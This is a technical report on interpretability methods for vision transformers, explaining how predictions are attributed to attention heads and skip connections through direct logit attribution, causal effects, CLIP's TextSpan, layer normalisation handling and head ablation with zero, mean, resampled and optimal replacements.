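# Attributing vision transformer predictions to attention heads and skip connections

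## Attention heads, skip connections and what importance means

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that recognises images by cutting them into small squares and passing information between the squares over a series of layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by applying the transformer architecture, already common in language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Many systems for classifying images and marking out the objects in them now use ViTs.

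Every layer of a ViT contains attention heads, which move information from one part of the image to another, and skip connections, which carry the network's current state past the layer unchanged so that the layer only adds to it. Someone who wants to know why a ViT labelled a photograph "dog" can ask which pixels mattered, which heads mattered, and how much of the answer came through the skip connections. The last two questions are hard to pose because "mattered" has several exact meanings for a part inside a network, and these can give different numbers for the same head on the same image.

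### From image to prediction

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, for example 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, called a token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, a token has 768 entries. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token to record where the patch was in the image. It also puts a class token in front, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

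The tokens then pass through a stack of identical-looking blocks with different learned weights. If x stands for all the tokens entering a block, the block computes

x' = x + attention(norm(x))

x'' = x' + MLP(norm(x'))

Here "norm" is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. Tokens exchange information only in the attention step. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The bare x in the first line and the bare x' in the second are the skip connections. ViT-Base has 12 blocks and therefore 24 skip connections.

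After the last block, the network normalises the class token once more, and a final linear layer turns it into one score per class, called a logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. These steps don't use the patch tokens, so information from the image can affect the prediction only if attention has carried it to the class token.

Because each block only ever adds to what it received, the two equations unroll into a sum. The final state of the class token is its starting vector, plus what every attention layer added to it, plus what every MLP added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, each layer reads from it and writes back to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer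 cancels it. Their subject was language models, but the algebra carries over. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote out the same sum for the ViT inside CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. (The last normalisation stands between the sum and the logits, which complicates exact bookkeeping.)

A skip connection is odd to score because it has no weights and computes nothing. A score for its importance must measure either what would happen if the network lost that path, or how much of the state after a layer was already there before that layer.

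### One attention layer as a sum over heads

Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. ViT-Base has 12 per layer, and ViT-Large and ViT-Huge have 16. Across all blocks, this makes 144 heads in ViT-Base, 384 in ViT-Large and 512 in ViT-Huge.

Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token, a query, a key and a value. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) glosses the query as a question, the key as a measure of how relevant a token is to that question, and the value as the information the token sends in reply. For token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and applies a softmax. The results are the attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to one over j. The head's result for token i is the weighted average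 of the values:

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Textbook accounts then say that the layer stacks the results of all heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by an output matrix W_O. In ViT-Base each head returns 64 numbers, twelve heads make 768, and W_O maps these 768 numbers to the 768 entries of a token. Put this way the heads seem to be blended together in the last step, so that no head has an output of its own. They do have one. Cut W_O into twelve slices, one for the 64 numbers from each head. Multiplying a stacked vector by the whole matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each piece by its own slice and adding:

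[r¹, r², …, r¹²] W_O = r¹ W_O¹ + r² W_O² + … + r¹² W_O¹²

Elhage and colleagues point out that the stacked form is still used because it allows one large, efficient multiplication, but that the sum is the better way to think about what the layer does. Each term in the sum is one head's contribution to the residual stream. The only part that belongs to no head is a constant vector that many implementations add at the end.

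Each r is an average over tokens, so Gandelsman and colleagues write the layer's addition to the class token as a double sum over heads and tokens. Each term is an attention weight times a linearly transformed token. For the image above, one layer of ViT-Base gives 12 × 197 = 2,364 vectors.

Heads in the same layer read the same input, and their outputs do not affect one another. Heads in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, because a head in block 2, for example, reads a residual stream to which the heads in block 1 have already added their outputs. Most of the difficulty in scoring heads arises because their outputs add together but are not independent.

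### Importance for a pixel and for an internal unit

Methods for scoring input pixels came first, and the vocabulary of head scoring descends from them. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared thirteen such methods on ViTs and on older convolutional networks, and all of them assign a number to each pixel or patch for a chosen class c. The simplest, saliency, is the size of the gradient: if F_c is the class score and x the image, the importance of a pixel is |∂F_c/∂x|, or how fast the score moves when the pixel changes a little. Integrated gradients instead picks a baseline image x', often plain black, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from x' to x:

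(x − x') × ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x dα

Occlusion methods cover part of the image and record how the score changes.

All of these assume that a pixel is a free input, meaning that one can change it without changing any other pixel and that nothing earlier in the network determines it. But the network computes a head's output from the image through all the earlier layers, so a high score for a head leaves open where the head got its information. Overwriting the output may also put the network in a state that no real image would produce, so researchers disagree about what to replace it with: zeros, an average over many images, or the value from another image. Later units also use the output. If head A influences the prediction partly by changing what head B does, the scores for A and B can both include the same part of the prediction, and adding them counts that part twice.

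Papers also use head scores for two purposes, often without specifying which. The first is to study the heads themselves. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed heads from trained ViTs one at a time and measured effects including the drop in the true class's probability. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) also studies what role each head plays and which heads drive performance, with the aim of deleting the rest. The second purpose is to combine the heads' maps of attention weights over the image into one heat map of the regions the network attended to. A head's score is then its weight in the combination. Attention rollout, a common method of this kind, averages the heads of each layer equally, while *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists others that use gradients, such as Grad-SAM and GMAR. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical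 Visual Token Selection* (2026) ranks the heads of one layer by a confidence score and treats the top ones as "visual heads" that can locate the salient image tokens worth keeping.

A score that works well for drawing heat maps can be a poor measure of how much a head matters to a prediction, and vice versa. Gandelsman and colleagues found heads in CLIP whose outputs line up with descriptions of number ("image with six subjects"), colour or geographical place. A head that tracks how many people are in a photograph could matter a great deal to a prediction and still produce a map that outlines no object. Conversely, a head may trace a dog's silhouette closely but write something to the residual stream that later layers barely use. Researchers can test a heat map by comparing it with the object's position or by masking the highlighted pixels, but a claim about a head needs a test on the head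 itself.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose one replaces a head's output on some image and asks what happens to the logit. The answer depends on what the rest of the network may do in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the possibilities for language models using the standard vocabulary of causal inference, and the definitions apply to any network of this type. Write h for the head's actual output and h̃ for the replacement. Write m for the outputs of all later units on the unaltered run, and m̃ for the outputs they would have if they recomputed after the replacement. With y(·,·) as the resulting logit:

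- total effect = y(h, m) − y(h̃, m̃)
- direct effect = y(h, m) − y(h̃, m)
- indirect effect = y(h, m) − y(h, m̃)

The total effect is what one sees on replacing the output and running the rest of the network as usual. For the direct effect, the experimenter replaces the output but holds every later unit at its original value, so the change can reach the logit only along the skip connections. The indirect effect reverses this: the head's own output stays in the final sum, and the later units behave as though it had changed. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. The order here makes a positive number mean that the head supported the class.)

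If the logit is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect, because the change in h and the shift in m contribute separate terms to the sum. Normalising the final state breaks this equality slightly unless one holds its scale fixed.

In a ViT that predicts from the class token, a head's direct effect includes only what the head adds to that token. The head also adds to the 196 patch tokens, but those additions can affect the logit only through later heads. An early head that only changes the patch tokens therefore has a direct effect of zero, however much the prediction depends on it.

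Mediation analysis uses the same terms differently, which can cause confusion. It intervenes on the *input* and treats the head as a mediator between input and output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) studies gender bias in language models by changing the input, and defines a head's "indirect effect" as the part of the resulting change in output that passes *through* that head. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the three effects in the same way. For McGrath and colleagues, a head's indirect effect is what passes from the head through *later* units. A head at the very end of the network therefore has no indirect effect in their sense, though it could have a large one in the mediation sense. The rest of this report uses the terms as defined by the three formulas above.

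A layer's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect, because later layers can compensate when its output is removed. McGrath and colleagues found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a useful part should take away its own contribution and also disrupt whatever depended on it. But when they knocked out a layer's output on factual prompts, the logit often fell by less than that layer's direct effect, and outside the late layers the two measures were poorly correlated. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

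Their toy model shows how a unit's total and direct effects can differ. An input u sets a unit to x = u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later unit that can read x. If f is a backup that stays at 0 while x is intact and supplies u otherwise, the output remains u when x is set to zero. If f is an eraser, always equal to −x, the output is 0 both before and after x is set to zero. In both cases the total effect of x is zero and the direct effect is u, although x was the source of the output in the first case and f cancelled its contribution in the second. Neither effect can therefore be used as a substitute for the other, and even both together do not determine what the unit was doing.

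### Why attention weights are not importance

Attention weights are available for every prediction without extra computation and make attractive pictures, so people have long read them as importance scores. The debate over whether this is justified began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as sentiment classification, and compared the weights on words with two measures of importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting the word. Agreement was mostly weak. For film reviews in the IMDB dataset, the rank correlation with the gradient measure was about 0.37 (where 1 is perfect agreement). They could also build very different attention patterns that left the prediction practically unchanged. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processed each word separately, the IMDB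 correlation rose to about 0.65. This matters for ViTs, which Jain and Wallace did not test, because after several blocks of mixing, a patch token no longer represents only its own patch, so attention to the token is not quite attention to that part of the image.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model because the attention weights were trained together with the rest of it. The alternative patterns did poorly on a diagnostic they devised. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, use the exchange to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to people, and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes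 on the model. Attention maps are often plausible, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they are faithful. The debate has roughly settled on this position. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) grants that the weights do not directly determine outputs, and uses them as one ingredient among others.

The attention weights A_ij alone don't show how much a head contributes, because the head adds Σ_j A_ij v_j multiplied by its slice of W_O. A head can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much this matters in four language models. They replaced the attention weight with a product of three factors: the weight itself, the length of the transformed value vector relative to the layer's output, and the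 cosine of the angle between the two. The product is negative when the transformed value vector points against the output. They then deleted tokens in order of each score. Raw attention weights were the worst predictor of which deletions would hurt the model, adding vector length helped, and adding direction gave the best results.

Even that repair leaves out what later layers do with a head's output, which is the larger omission. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) scored each of the 384 heads in V-JEPA, a video transformer, by how much accuracy fell when random sets of heads containing it were switched off. The size of a head's immediate effect on the network did not predict this score. The correlation between importance rank and the change just after the attention step was −0.05 (negative because rank 1 is the most important head), and after the same block's MLP it was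 still a weak −0.21. Switching off a block's MLP also changed the relative importance of some heads in that block. A head's importance therefore depends partly on the layers that come after it, and its attention map cannot show this dependence.

This mix-up still occurs. *Eyes on Target* (2025), on detecting objects in video from head-mounted cameras, defines a head's importance as its attention weight averaged over all pairs of patches and all images. Taken literally, this definition cannot rank heads, because each token's weights sum to one, so with L tokens the average over all pairs is 1/L for every head.

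### A network small enough to score by hand

The different scores are easiest to compare on an example with simple arithmetic. The example network has two blocks with one head each, and no MLPs or normalisation. The example covers one image and one class, and includes only what each part adds to that class's logit, so every quantity is a single number rather than the vector a real network would have.

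- The input supplies s = 1.
- Head A, in block 1, writes a = 2.
- Head B, in block 2, writes b = 3 − a = 1.
- The logit is s + a + b = 4.

The skip connection in block 1 carries s past head A, and the one in block 2 carries s + a past head B. Head B reads head A's output, a, and adds more when A adds less. The numbers are invented, but B is a graded version of the backup unit in McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

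## What each head adds to the output directly

The logit of the example network is a sum, s + a + b = 1 + 2 + 1, so the simplest way to score its parts is to use each term as a score. The input gets 1, head A gets 2 and head B gets 1, so half of the logit comes from A. The same method works for a real ViT, but the terms are vectors instead of numbers, and a normalisation step comes between their sum and the logits.

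### From a sum of vectors to shares of a logit

Write z⁰ for the class token's starting vector. With every attention layer split into its heads, the unrolled sum from the previous section gives the class token's state after the last block L:

z^L = z⁰ + Σ_l Σ_h a^{l,h} + Σ_l m^l

Here a^{l,h} is the vector that head h of block l adds to the class token, and m^l is the vector that the block's MLP adds. For ViT-Base the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2024) divides an attention layer's constant vector equally among its heads. The sum is exact because each term is the unit's actual output on that image, which already includes the influence of all earlier units.

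To get from vectors to numbers one needs a direction for the class. In a ViT trained on labelled images, the final linear layer holds one vector w_c for each class c, and the logit is the dot product of w_c with the final state, plus a constant b_c. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the dot product distributes over the sum:

logit_c = w_c · z⁰ + Σ_l Σ_h w_c · a^{l,h} + Σ_l w_c · m^l + b_c

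w_c · a^{l,h} is the head's signed share of the logit. It is positive if the head's output points partly along the class direction w_c, negative if it points partly against it, and zero if the two are at right angles, however long the output vector is. Researchers on language models call this direct logit attribution. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the same projection to the whole running state of supervised ViTs after each block, and found that the correct class rose in the ranking from block to block.

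Gandelsman and colleagues brought the head-by-head version to ViTs with their work on CLIP. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Its text encoder turns a sentence such as "An image of a dog" into a vector, a matrix P maps the class token into the same space, and the class whose sentence is most similar to the image wins. The sentence's vector t_c takes the place of w_c, and a head's share is t_c · P a^{l,h}. (The similarity is a cosine, so CLIP also divides by the length of the image's vector, but that length is the same for every class and cannot change the winner.)

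Each head's output is a sum over tokens, so one can also group the terms by token to get a heat map. Gandelsman and colleagues used these heat maps to classify pixels as object or background in 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects, and got 75.2 per cent of pixels right. Grad-CAM, a gradient method and the best of the six alternatives on this measure, reached 70.3 per cent.

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a head that adds 2 to the logit of every class has a share of 2 in each but no influence on the probabilities. Explaining why the network gave "dog" a higher probability than "wolf" therefore requires the difference between the two class directions. In the terms of the previous section, a share is the direct effect of a head when its output is replaced with a vector of zeros. If the replacement is instead the head's average output over many images, the direct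 effect is the share minus the average share, so a head with the same output on every image has a direct effect of zero, however large its share.

The skip connections get no share at all, since they only deliver the other terms to the end.

### What to do about layer normalisation

Before the final projection, most ViTs apply a layer normalisation to the class token:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

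where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Most of this is harmless. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and multiplying by γ and adding β are linear operations. The division is the problem, because σ depends on all the terms at once and no head has a σ of its own.

Gandelsman and colleagues explain in their appendix that they run the network on the image, record μ and σ, and then treat both as constants. They merge the fixed scaling factor γ/√(σ² + ε) into P and split the remaining constant vector, made of β and the mean, equally among all the head-and-token terms. The terms then add up to the network's actual output for that image again. The normalisations at the entrance of each layer need no such treatment, because the sum consists of the layers' outputs.

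The equal split is a convention. Assigning each unit its own part of the mean instead would change the individual shares slightly but not their total. Freezing the scale is still the usual practice. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of transformers, folds the learned parameters into neighbouring layers and treats what remains as a reweighting of the contributions.

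But the scale is constant only while nothing in the model changes, so freezing it hides how a change to one head affects the contributions of the others. If removing a head would lower σ by 10 per cent, every remaining contribution would grow by about 11 per cent. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a zero-sum dynamic, in which a larger output from one unit shrinks the contributions of all the others.

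The size of this error has been studied more in language models than in ViTs. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the share of every head in GPT-2 Small with its exact direct effect on 1,000 text sequences. They found the exact effect by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalising again. The average gap was 49 per cent of the average size of the effect, and it was zero in a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing a head changes the normalisation scale, which offsets around 30 per cent of the head's direct effect on average.

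However, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its analysis of one arithmetic task with exact direct effects and found essentially the same results, though with different magnitudes. This is some reason to trust the order of the shares more than their sizes. ViTs also divide by σ, but the error may not be equally large in them.

### Which layers write the answer in CLIP

With the sum in hand, Gandelsman and colleagues asked which of its terms CLIP needs in order to classify images. They used three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, meaning accuracy without any training on ImageNet's labels. For each unit under test they replaced its term in the final sum with the average of that term over the validation images. Later layers still read the unit's real output, so the experiment touches direct effects only. Averaging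 the terms of all MLPs at once gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy, unchanged (%) | Accuracy, all MLP terms averaged (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

They then did the same with the attention layers, starting from the first and averaging one more layer each time. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, then dropped steeply. In ViT-L-14, those four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads.

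Replacing the MLP terms with their averages removes only what varies from image to image, so the experiment does not show that the MLPs add next to nothing to the output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes the MLPs' direct contributions as close to constant, but a constant can be large. When Basile and colleagues set the MLP terms of OpenCLIP's ViT-L to zero instead of to their averages, mean accuracy over ten datasets fell from 70 to 62 per cent. The two drops can't be compared directly because the datasets differ, but a larger loss is what one would expect if the MLPs supply an offset that the rest of the sum relies on.

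### Describing a head in words

A share says how much a head contributed to one class. CLIP's shared space for images and text also makes it possible to ask what a head contributes in general, and Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called TextSpan. For one head it works as follows:

1. Run many images through the network and record the head's output on each, mapped into the shared space.
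2. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder. The pool here has 3,498 sentences, written by ChatGPT. Keep only the part of each sentence's vector that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every recorded output, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all recorded outputs and from all the sentences.
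5. Go back to step 3 until the list has the desired length, for example 60 sentences.

Step 4 ensures that each new sentence accounts for variation that the earlier ones did not. Because step 3 uses variance, a direction that the head adds equally to every image never gets a description.

Some of the resulting lists have a clear theme. In the second-to-last layer of ViT-L-14, the top sentences for one head describe photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. Those for another head in that layer describe a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and those for a third describe winter, spring and autumn scenes. Other lists have no clear theme. For example, the top sentences for one head four layers from the end include "A bowl", "A bottle" and "Nostalgic pathways". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentences,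 or that the head may make sense only together with others.

The sentences have better evidence behind them than the names people give to heads. When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out everything except the last four attention layers of ViT-L-14, and kept only the part of each remaining head's output that 60 sentences could express, accuracy fell only from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent. ChatGPT's sentences also did better than common English words or random directions at every list length. These results test the whole list of sentences, whereas a name such as "letters" or "shapes" is a person's summary of the first few entries. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan itself assigns no concept labels, and proposes a consistency score for how well a head's descriptions fit the label someone has chosen.

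Basile and colleagues explain why a short list can work. They prove that TextSpan is, with small modifications, a form of matching pursuit, an older family of signal-processing algorithms that rebuild a signal from a few entries of a dictionary. These algorithms work well when the signal has few dimensions, as the outputs of ViT heads do. In the large ViTs they examined, the direction along which a head's output varies most accounts for about half of the variance in early layers and about a tenth in late ones. For the letters head, describing this direction gives nearly the same sentences as applying TextSpan to the full output. For other heads, the two lists differ, and a one-word label leaves out much of what the head does.

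They also found that most direct terms are unnecessary for any one task. They ranked the heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L by how closely each head's output correlated with the full output, kept the top 5 per cent and set every other term to zero. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 71 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the full sum and 33 per cent when they kept a random 5 per cent of heads. Using labelled examples to choose the heads raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 54 to 85 per cent, so some terms can interfere with others.

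Their ResiDual method uses this by learning a weight for each main direction of each unit's output, without changing the network's own weights. On photographed house numbers it reached 86 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a trained linear map on the final output. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) takes the difference to mean that useful information in specialised heads is obscured when all the terms are added. A few heads can therefore do a task well even if the sum scores low on it.

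Intervening on a head is a more demanding check on its description. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in a CLIP ViT-L-14 that carry information about gender or age when the task is to recognise occupations. They added 42 occupations and six demographic terms to TextSpan's pool, so that "female" was compared with thousands of ordinary descriptions, and selected suspect heads with a separate similarity score. Replacing the outputs of four late heads with their averages lowered the association between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy rose slightly. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers did not have this effect.

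The change is small, though, and the selection thresholds had been tuned on the same measure and images. The effects for age were weaker and less consistent. A later section covers how researchers have used the same kind of intervention to correct errors that come from an image's background.

### Other networks

The derivation above assumes a plain ViT with a class token, and TextSpan assumes a matching text encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) removed both restrictions. The sum is tedious to write out by hand for some later designs. Swin, for example, computes attention only within small windows of the image and merges neighbouring patches between stages, and other networks average all tokens at the end. The paper's program starts at the final representation and works backwards through the recorded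 operations that produced it. It carries the split through each linear operation to its inputs and stops at each nonlinear one. The resulting direct contributions add up to the representation, whatever the architecture.

To describe each unit in text, a separate linear map takes its contributions into CLIP's space. The maps are trained so that the mapped contributions add up to approximately CLIP's own vector for the image. A penalty keeps each map close to a pure rotation, because otherwise a map could amplify a minor feature of a head until it looked like the main one. The maps were checked on DeiT, a ViT trained on ImageNet's labels, whose heads can also be described directly with the model's own class vectors. On average, 18.5 per cent of the top ten descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8 per cent when all units shared a single map. Descriptions of heads outside CLIP are therefore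 considerably less certain than those within it.

Their most important finding is that direct effects are concentrated in the last four layers of only some models. They averaged out the direct contributions of six networks, starting from the last layer and working backwards. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to zero within a few layers for CLIP and for DINOv2, a model trained without labels on a different collection of images. For the four networks trained on ImageNet itself (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been averaged out. MaxViT lost almost no accuracy from the last four. DINO was also trained without labels, so the difference in this small sample follows the training data rather than the use of labels. Scoring only the late heads of an ImageNet classifier may therefore miss a good part of the direct contributions.

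In these networks, Balasubramanian and colleagues also found many units that encode the same feature and, in the larger networks, units that don't respond strongly to any feature on their own. They therefore gave each unit a graded score for every feature, so a head has one score for colour, another for shape, and so on, rather than a single role. The score measures how closely the unit's contribution follows the full representation within the directions that describe the feature, such as "striped" and "spotted" for pattern.

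Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, argue that a head is too coarse a unit, because a model has fewer heads than learned concepts and each head must handle several. They studied the versions of CLIP that use a ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, in place of a ViT. In these models, only the final stage, where one attention layer pools the output of the last convolutional block, can be split into an exact sum. Before that stage, the network sets negative values to zero after every skip addition, and doing this to a sum is different from doing it to each term.

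They split that stage by head and by neuron, where a neuron is one channel of the last block's output. Each neuron-head pair contributes the part of the neuron's signal that reaches the output through that head. Using one direction per pair reproduced the model's accuracy of 70.7 per cent, while using one direction per neuron gave 66.9 per cent. The pairs' contributions are also sparse, since averaging out 80 per cent of the pairs lowered accuracy by only about 5 per cent. In one example, the top words were "slr", "vantage" and "jetta" for the head and "wings", "butterfly" and "kite" for the neuron, and the pair responded mostly to butterflies on clothing.

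Some pairs still mix unrelated concepts, so the finer split only reduces the problem. The measurements are on ResNets, but the counting argument applies equally to a ViT-L-14 in which 64 heads write almost everything that distinguishes one image from another.

### When the shares mislead

In the example network, head B adds 3 − a, so its output depends on head A. If B instead always added 1, the shares on this image would still be 1, 2 and 1, even though A would no longer influence B. Direct shares don't measure such influence, which limits what we can conclude from a small share.

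The MLPs of CLIP are the clearest case. Averaging out their direct terms costs a few points of accuracy at most, which might suggest that one could do without them. In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues followed the output of each MLP neuron one step further, into the attention heads of later layers and from there to the final sum. If the neuron has activation p_i at token i and adds its output along the direction w, this second-order effect is

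Σ_l' Σ_h Σ_i p_i α_i^{l',h} P W^{l',h} w

where l' runs over the later layers, α_i^{l',h} is the attention weight from the class token to token i, and W^{l',h} is the head's fixed linear map from a token to its output. In a 12-layer CLIP model, ViT-B-32, they averaged out the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6 per cent. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In the larger ViT-L-14 the losses were smaller and spread over more layers.

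These MLPs matter a great deal because they prepare the tokens that the late heads take as input. Even this measure is incomplete, since it holds the attention weights at their original values and so ignores any influence the neuron has on them. When Gandelsman and colleagues instead replaced the activations themselves and let the rest of the network recompute, accuracy fell only to 52.3 per cent, which they attributed to later parts of the network compensating for the loss.

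Earlier heads also build up class information in the patch tokens, which are not counted in any direct share. Vilas and colleagues found that in the last block of a supervised ViT-B/32, 61 per cent of patch tokens ranked the correct class first when projected onto the class directions. When they cut all attention between different patches, the figure fell to 0.12 per cent.

A large share can be just as misleading. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studies a four-layer language model in which one first-layer head writes a vector that six of the eight third-layer heads then largely remove. The writing head's share and the erasing heads' share had a correlation of −0.70, so much of the first head's apparent contribution was gone by the end.

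Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which the first head had a substantial share in the right answer. One sentence described something in a cupboard, either on the top or on the "bottom", and the head seemed to favour "bottom". When they fed the head unrelated text, its share stayed the same, so it could not have been using the sentence to find the answer. The four other heads with the highest shares on each prompt did react strongly to the change of text. They recommend checking direct shares against activation patching, which replaces a unit's output with its output on another input and reruns all later layers.

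## Switching off one head at a time

To include what a head does through later units, researchers measure its total effect by switching it off, which they call ablation.

In the example network, setting head A's output to zero makes head B write 3 − 0 = 3. The logit is then 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, the same as before. Setting only head B's output to zero gives a logit of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. So removing A doesn't change the logit and removing B lowers it by 1, although A writes twice as much as B in the intact network.

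### Procedure and cost

For a single image, the procedure is:

1. Run the unaltered network and record the logit or probability of the class.
2. Run it again with one head's output overwritten at every token, and let all later layers recompute.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.
4. Put the head back and repeat with the next one.

Switching off one head at a time takes one forward pass per head, plus one clean pass with every head on. DeiT-Small has 12 blocks of six heads, so it needs 73 passes per image. ViT-Base needs 145 and ViT-Huge 513. Switching off a head doesn't affect earlier blocks, so one can store their output from the clean pass and restart from the head's own block, which saves about half the work. Kadem and Zheng credit the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little.

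To switch off a head, one can overwrite either its short vector before the output matrix W_O is applied or the resulting vector afterwards. The two are equivalent because the head's slice of W_O is a fixed linear map. The choice of replacement vector matters much more.

### What to put in the head's place

Researchers use four main replacements:

- **Zero:** a vector of zeros.
- **Mean:** the head's average output over a set of images.
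- **Resampling:** the head's output on another image, drawn at random.
- **Optimal constant:** the fixed vector that disturbs the model's predictions least, which one has to find by training.

Setting a head's output to zero is the most literal way to remove it, but the later layers were trained on a residual stream that always included that output. Suppose a head adds 3 to the "dog" logit of every image. On photographs of dogs, the other units contribute 2 to "dog" and 4 to "wolf", so the network predicts "dog", with logits of 5 and 4. On photographs of wolves, they contribute 0 to "dog" and 4 to "wolf", so the network predicts "wolf", with logits of 3 for "dog" and 4 for "wolf". Zero ablation lowers the "dog" logit on dog photographs to 2, so the network labels every image "wolf" and accuracy on an even mixture drops from 100 to 50 per cent. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with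 its average, which is also 3, so the predictions don't change. Resampling the output from another image gives the same result, since the head adds 3 on every image.

So the same head looks vital in one test and irrelevant in the other. The network depends on the 3, but a fixed offset could replace the head's output because it carries no information about the image. The mean is therefore the better choice for measuring what the head contributes to telling dogs from wolves.

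Replacing a head's output with its mean can also insert a vector the head never writes. For example, if a head writes v on half of the images and −v on the other half, its mean is zero. Resampling avoids this by inserting the head's output on another image, but that output carries information about the wrong image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the head's output carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the information in the replacement, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

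The optimal constant keeps spoofing as small as possible. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, as in resampling, its expected damage is an average of the damage from each constant it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. The best constant therefore does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the input, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation must be spoofing.

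Li and Janson measured this extra damage in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median head or MLP block, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling it and 33.0 per cent as much as using its mean. Most of the damage measured with the usual replacements on this task therefore came from the replacement itself. They also compared each method's ranking of the units with the ranking from a hand-made replacement, the unit's output on the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

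Finding the optimal constant requires a training run for each head. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations in language models, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 gradient descent steps, each on 20 examples. For 72 heads, that is up to 72,000 steps before the first score, though the same constants can then be used for every image. Li and Janson's version also can't reveal a harmful head, because it measures damage as distance from the original model's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

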